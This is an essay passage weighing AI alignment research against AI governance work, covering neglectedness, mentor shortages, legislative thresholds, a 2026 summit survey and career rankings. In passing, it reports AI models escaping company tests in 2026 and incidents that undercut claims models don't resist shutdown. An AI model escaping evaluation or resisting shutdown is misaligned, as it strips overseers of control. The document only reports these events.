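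Suppose a field has 50 senior researchers, each able to supervise three beginners. Once all 150 places are full, another beginner adds almost nothing, while another senior researcher adds their own work and three more places. Either one raises the headcount by one. A student who sees that only a few hundred people work on alignment may reasonably conclude that the field needs more people, but it may not yet have room to supervise them.

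*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring, also found that technical research had strong programmes for bringing in young researchers but lacked senior people to guide them, while governance had some programmes, but less robust ones. A beginner may therefore find less organised training in governance, but someone with ten years' experience in government could be useful there without it. The shortage of mentors in alignment is a bigger drawback for beginners, and it makes an experienced alignment researcher more valuable than one would guess from the headcount.

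### Political thresholds

Passing a law requires a minimum number of votes, and support well below that minimum may achieve nothing. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes out of 100, and advocates can forecast its support only roughly, with a standard deviation of five votes. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, winning over one more legislator changes the bill's chances like this:

| Expected votes | Chance of passing | Gain from one more supporter |
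|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| 45 | 14% | 4.8 points |
| 50 | 46% | 8.0 points |
| 60 | 97% | 1.1 points |

The sixteenth-from-last supporter seems to add almost nothing on this measure, yet a campaign that raises the total from 35 to 50 gains about three points per supporter. The value of early advocates' work therefore depends on others continuing it. The contest model used earlier for lobbying leaves this out, because in that model each additional advocate adds less than the one before if the opposition stays the same.

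Alignment may have thresholds too. *Against neglectedness* points out that in some fields progress does little good until people combine the results at the end, and a complete solution to alignment might be like that. But nobody knows how much work such a solution would take, and Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns applies to problems whose difficulty is unknown. A legislature's threshold, by contrast, is public, and advocates can often tell that they are far from it.

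A failed bill can still prepare the way for a later one, as SB 1047 did for SB 53. Advocates can also break a large demand into smaller ones. In a 2024 post in *tlevin's Quick takes*, a running thread on the EA Forum, tlevin (2023) suggested that the more effective groups in Washington tend to seek small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for next time. Each small win has a lower threshold, so results increase more gradually with effort.

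Rules can also become more effective as more governments adopt them. Donny Feng gives AI safety laws as an example of such increasing returns, and legislation as an example of work that takes a lot of effort before it brings any benefit. If only one country requires tests before a powerful model is trained, a developer can train it elsewhere. The tenth country to adopt the rule may remove the last convenient alternative, even though the campaign will look crowded by then. An alignment method depends less on wide adoption, because it can make one developer's model safer even if no other developer uses it. Thresholds and increasing returns therefore make headcounts more misleading in governance than in alignment.

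### Do returns diminish in practice?

Defenders of the logarithmic rule reply that studies of research, lobbying and campaign spending generally find diminishing returns. They also argue that even if every project has increasing returns up to some size, sensible funders will fund the best projects first, so the field as a whole will have diminishing returns. And returns can't increase forever, they add, because the chance of a catastrophe can't fall below zero.

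The theoretical argument for diminishing returns is strong for large fields, but the evidence from research is weaker than it looks. Studies often measure how many researchers it takes to double some output. For computer chips, doubling the number of transistors takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But a doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds roughly 58,000 times as many as before. Returns per researcher therefore fell in percentage terms but rose in the total number of transistors added.

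Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the marginal returns to research and development in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. This shows that a field can grow for decades without its marginal returns falling. It doesn't show that spending more in any one year would have raised returns, since better tools or larger markets could have made research more productive at every level of spending. The benefit that matters from alignment research is the total reduction in risk, which has a ceiling, so the chip example gives little reason to expect increasing returns indefinitely.

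The evidence on lobbying doesn't clearly support either side. Lobbying tends to work better on issues that get little public attention, but that comparison between issues doesn't show that a second dollar spent on the same issue achieves less than the first. Phenomenal World's *Poetry Machine* quotes a book on lobbying that found surprisingly weak links between an organisation's resources and its success in changing policy. Defending the existing policy predicted success better than having more money. Advocates of new AI laws are therefore at a disadvantage, however few of them there are, while those trying to stop Congress from overriding existing state laws are better placed.

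Logarithmic returns are still a reasonable starting assumption for technical safety and governance, since each field has several hundred people and many separate projects, but a poor one for a single bill or a research programme with ten staff.

### Broad fields and particular jobs

Linsefors (2023) points out in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* that a field can attract plenty of effort while some approaches within it get very little. A commenter on tlevin's thread gave an example from AI policy: information security in the US government isn't very neglected, but standards for the data centres that train frontier models are. Someone who ruled out government security work because of its total headcount would miss the chance to work on those standards.

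Drawing a field's boundaries generously causes the opposite error. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to mistakes in back-of-the-envelope estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, describes how it can happen:

1. Start with a field of ordinary merit.
2. Add nearby problems that are a thousand times as important but that nobody works on, and that perhaps nobody can solve.
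3. Assume that solvability varies by no more than a factor of 100, and mark the field down by that much.

The field now looks ten times as good, although one more person would do the same work. Governance is more prone to this error because people define it as broadly as helping humanity through the transition to advanced AI. In an estimate that uses this definition, a policy analyst can get credit for the value of a good long-term future while spending the year on the wording of an incident-reporting rule.

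Treating the whole risk as the scale of alignment research can also mislead. According to the guide, no amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero, in part because a developer might not use the methods. If alignment research could remove at most 60% of a risk worth 1,000 units, its scale is 600, and using 1,000 instead overstates the value of another researcher by two thirds. Governance has limits too, since a law can't make developers use a safety method that nobody has invented.

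### Should people stop using neglectedness?

In March 2025, tlevin proposed dropping neglectedness and judging importance and tractability directly, given the resources already in place. On this view, the amount of resources is only indirect evidence of tractability, because people may have used them badly. The usual framework also replaces the hard question of what more effort would achieve with two other hard questions, and treats solvability as if it were constant.

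tlevin's main worry was that people reject good projects simply because they aren't neglected. American politics is crowded, yet effective altruists had started or funded polling and message-testing groups that outperformed established ones. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, and Open Philanthropy still found work worth funding, including research on protein design that later won a Nobel Prize.

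Dickens disagreed, saying he couldn't think of a good intervention that wasn't neglected. He argued that scientific research was far too broad a category to be a useful counterexample. Another reader, Karthik Tadepalli, added that every neglected field is part of some larger field that isn't, so finding good grants within a crowded field doesn't discredit neglectedness as a criterion. He also described a case that a donor could misjudge by considering only importance and tractability. If many think tanks were already planning polls on AI safety and had funders ready, another donor's money would change nothing, however useful the polls were. tlevin accepted that it matters whether someone else will do the work.

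Direct assessment can include that question, though. Suppose you would produce 10 units of good a year in a safety post at an AI company, and the next-best candidate would produce 9. At a small verification group, you would produce 4 units in a post that would otherwise stay empty. Taking the first job adds 1 unit and taking the second adds 4. You can work this out from facts about the two posts, without knowing the total headcount in alignment or governance.

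A better defence of neglectedness is that other people can check a count. Readers of McAleese's list, for instance, caught a duplicate entry. If one person thinks a treaty has a 1% chance and another thinks it has 20%, they have no comparable list to consult, and each may just be restating what they already believed. But this advantage is limited, because people still disagree about who belongs on the list. They also still have to guess tractability, since calculating k/R requires k.

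Counts are most useful for narrowing a list of fields too long to study one by one. Someone choosing between alignment and governance has only two to study, and *Against neglectedness* argues that even a shallow look at a cause is better evidence than its neglectedness. Talking to a few people who work in these fields would probably help more with the choice than a better count would, particularly in governance, where one job may involve a bill about to pass and another a report that no official will read.

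Personal fit can also outweigh any plausible difference in headcount. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. If an average newcomer is 20% more valuable in governance because fewer people work there, someone who would be twice as productive in alignment would still do more good in alignment, other things being equal. Fit matters most for researchers and founders, including policy researchers and people starting advocacy groups as well as alignment researchers. It matters much less for donors, who can pay someone else to do the work.

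## What do people working on AI risk say needs more effort?

Many leaders of work on AI risk say advocacy and policy need extra effort more urgently than technical research does. The clearest evidence is a survey from February 2026, but its 59 respondents mostly came from one part of the field. Respondents in some other surveys and interviews leaned towards technical work, though none of them were asked quite the same question.

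### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees how large the risk was, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and where resources should go. They published answers only from the 59 people who agreed to share them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the report, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

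The respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The median respondent thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2033. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

The organisers asked whether, "on the current margin", the community tackling existential risks should direct more or fewer resources towards each of several kinds of risk. Answers ran from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2). Human takeover using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, each average would have a standard error of about 0.13, so the first average is clearly positive but the second is hard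 to distinguish from zero.

The organisers also asked which sub-fields it was "most important to direct significantly more resources to", and let people choose up to three. The most common choices among the 58 responses were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (persuading companies to change what they do) and US-China relations. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth of 14 options, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

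That is a weak result for technical research, but the other 85% didn't necessarily want less of it. Even if everyone had used all three choices, the average option would have had only 21% support. A respondent who considered technical research the fourth most urgent area looks the same in these figures as one who would have cut its budget. Someone who thought governance only slightly more urgent could also have used all three choices on the leading options.

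The question behind the −0.14 was about a risk, not a method, so the score doesn't show what respondents thought of alignment research either. A treaty that slows AI development, for example, could also prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. One respondent wanted a slowdown or pause to be a separate category and would have given it "much more".

### Objections to the survey

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of beliefs, which he associated with effective altruism and with two offices where many effective altruist organisations work. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also said that prominent people had promoted human takeover as a priority in widely read memos, which the organisers had put on the reading list. In his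 view, polling the readers and reporting that the field's leaders agreed would mostly amplify opinions that were already prominent.

An organiser accepted that the attendees were a selected group, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk, but thought Kulveit had overstated the effect of the memos. The organisers had recommended some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI did well in those votes, and some of the organisers' choices did less well. Many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser didn't have complete data on this.

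The dispute about memos matters most for the +0.78 figure. It matters less for the low ranking of technical research, since a reader persuaded that a dictator might use AI to seize power could still favour technical safeguards against it.

Another commenter listed five groups outside the circle Kulveit described:

- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which used to concentrate on technical alignment and now does mainly public outreach;
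- supporters of a pause in AI development;
- academic machine learning researchers;
- people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact;
- people around Anthropic.

An attendee thought two or three of these groups were decently represented. The gaps could bias the comparison in either direction. More people from MIRI and the pause movement would probably have shifted the answers further towards governance, while more academics and Anthropic staff might have shifted them back towards technical work.

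The commenter was also uneasy about averaging so many attendees together, because only a few people in each group do the original thinking. The commenter thought it would have been more informative to check whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each group.

Commenters also pointed out that respondents could read the question about resources in two ways. Some may have wanted the whole field to grow and answered "more" for nearly everything. Others may have imagined dividing a fixed sum, where more for one area means less for another. A −1 for misaligned AI might therefore mean that a respondent thought the work was harmful or wasteful, or only that they would move money from it to something else. The order of the two averages is more reliable than the minus sign, because under either reading respondents should give a higher score to the risk they consider more urgent.

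### Marginal value, not neglectedness

The survey measures respondents' judgement of marginal value, k/R, not just R. Someone may want more advocacy because few people do it, because it works unusually well, or because a political opportunity has just opened. One respondent said that all the issues deserved more support and that "my answers here focus primarily on which ones seem most neglected". Others gave different reasons. One wanted to prepare institutions to respond well to a serious but survivable AI accident, and another thought human takeover might be easier to explain to politicians.

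The split by timelines shows how much these other considerations matter. Respondents who saw at least an even chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards less. The number of people working on the problem was the same for both groups, so they must have disagreed about how much good the work would do, how soon it had to happen, or how many others would take it up in the meantime.

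Respondents' views about which problems are neglected can also depend on what they expect other people to do, and not just on how many people work on each problem now. One argued that national-security agencies were likely to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, so the existential-risk community should put less effort into that and more into authoritarian takeovers, which those same agencies were more likely to cause.

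The judgement may already be out of date. Respondents answered before AI models escaped from company tests that summer and before Public First had raised so much money for advocacy. Someone who ranked advocacy first in February could reasonably have ranked it lower by November, even if their other views had not changed.

### Earlier claims that each area was neglected

In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe called AI governance new and relatively neglected. He gave no headcount and argued mainly that the subject was larger than people assumed. Many people who worried about the long-term future pictured one superintelligent system escaping control. Dafoe also wanted them to consider a world with many interacting AI systems, and one in which AI changed society gradually, as electricity did.

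In those worlds, some of the danger is structural. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, climate change and new forms of offensive warfare, but it is hard to name one person who could have prevented them by behaving better. Making a single AI system safe may likewise do little to reduce structural risks. Dafoe compared work on such background causes to preventing cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can achieve more than investment in chemotherapy.

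Dafoe thought it imperative to work on every promising strand, and he was not arguing for taking people out of alignment. He also wanted researchers in the two fields to talk to each other. Aschenbrenner's later complaint about alignment is compatible with Dafoe's view, because each was comparing a small field with the size of its task. Governance has also grown a great deal since the 2020 essay, so anyone who still cites it as evidence of a shortage is relying on a description of a much smaller field.

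*Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, an EA Forum post by sammyboiz, compares the two and argues that much alignment research also improves capabilities, that outsiders can't get access to the most advanced models, and that a company might ignore a safeguard that was expensive to adopt. The last two points are reasons to doubt that another independent alignment researcher would add much, even if there are few of them. They apply less to someone a frontier company would hire.

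In the most detailed reply, a reader disputed a supporter's claim that alignment had turned out to be harder than expected. The reader argued that language models could reason and follow goals, yet generally did what users meant and showed no sign of trying to avoid being shut down. That argument relied on models of GPT-4's generation, and the incidents of 2026 make it much less reassuring. But another reader pointed out that easy alignment would also favour governance, since there would be less technical work to do. The two then agreed that the priority for governance is being able to delay dangerous systems if alignment is hard, while preventing misuse and war matters more if it is easy.

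*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reaches the same conclusion from the opposite assumption, arguing that if aligning a superintelligence is very hard, the world needs more political will to gain time. If both easy and hard alignment favour governance, the argument depends on whether political work can succeed, not on how difficult alignment is. Someone who doubts that treaties can work could accept every claim about alignment and still prefer technical research.

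### How much attention does governance get?

In 2025, two users of LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, asked why governance and outreach got so little attention there. They cited MIRI's change of strategy, the danger that people would gradually lose influence even over AI systems that behaved as intended, and ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians, which had surprised people in AI safety.

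One commenter questioned whether there was any shortage. They classed 34% of a set of posts tagged "AI" as clearly about or relevant to governance and another 12% as possibly so. One of the two users who had raised the question looked at the same list and, going by the titles, would have counted only 12% to 15%. Much of the difference came from posts that had policy implications but were mainly about something else.

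Forum posts are a poor measure of effort. One user's friend suggested that many of the most capable people had already moved into governance and had little reason to write for the forum. Another reader noted that several policy specialists published newsletters elsewhere. Someone who spends the week meeting congressional staff may publish nothing, while alignment researchers often post results to get comments from colleagues.

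In January 2026, EA Forum users voted on a topic for a week of debate. A proposal that policy approaches were currently more effective than technical alignment work came second, according to *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)*. The Forum's organisers then vetoed the top two topics without giving reasons, but said in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* that they might be able to hold one of those debates later in the year. The vote shows only that some users still wanted to discuss the proposal, since people could vote for it in the hope of arguing against it.

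### Other surveys and career rankings

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more support for technical work. When asked how AI safety might prevent disaster, the experts talked most about technical solutions, along with spreading a safety mindset, sensible regulation and building a basic science of AI. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' outward behaviour, and governance research. Their excitement isn't evidence that these areas lack people, and interpretability was already one of the larger areas of technical safety.

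Respondents in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* also tended not to favor policy, according to a reader who objected to the results. They valued a 5% improvement in American AI policy about as highly as 13 technical AI academics or $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. The reader thought this was far too low, because the American government can make binding rules for all the leading developers.

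Even if the valuation is right, it doesn't settle where a donor should give, because it compares a political result with the resources for other work. If $2 million of advocacy could reliably improve policy by 5%, then by the respondents' own figures it would be about four times as good as giving the money to the grantmaker. If the same improvement cost $50 million, advocacy would be a worse use of the money. That cost is hard to estimate, and a 5% improvement in policy is hard even to define.

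In August 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* ranked AI governance and policy first among its recommended career paths and moved technical safety research down to second. Only some of its reasons concerned a shortage of effort: governance was less developed, and industry opposition might mean more people were needed to argue for sensible policy. It also argued that governance could reduce misuse and other risks besides misalignment, and that developers might not use good safety methods consistently without rules. It cited the growing number of governance jobs too, although that growth is a sign that the field is becoming less neglected. 80,000 Hours still thought technical research would be the best choice for many people suited to it.

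80,000 Hours' more recent list, *Top career paths*, marked six paths as key bottlenecks as of June 2026, but didn't give an overall ranking. The six include technical governance, American electoral politics, grantmaking and AI safety fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into the field and helping them become useful. Technical safety research isn't marked, and neither are advocacy and AI policy research, two of the areas closest to the top choices in the summit survey. Two well-informed groups therefore disagree about which parts of governance most need help, though neither puts technical research at the top.

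Surveys about hiring are less useful for this comparison. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on AGI said who they wanted to hire and how applicants could prepare. The training programmes they mentioned most often prepare people for both technical and governance work. In another survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism named leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit. That suggests a need for people outside technical research, but an alignment laboratory may need a leader or a press officer as much as a policy group does.

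Another survey asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical research by importance and by how much progress $10 million could bring. Experts mostly rated areas they knew well, and the survey didn't include governance as a whole, so even a very high score for a technical area wouldn't show that it deserved money more than advocacy did. No survey or career ranking from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the two fields directly and put technical research first.

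*Building the field of AI safety*, a career review that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, argues that people drawn to AI safety tend to choose research or policy, leaving too few to recruit others, explain the subject to large audiences or give out grants. Before 2017, only a handful of organisations and individuals were doing serious research on catastrophic AI risk, so earlier recruiters can reasonably claim some credit for the field's growth. Newcomers who take up this work can put off choosing between alignment and governance for themselves, but they will soon have to decide which to recruit for.
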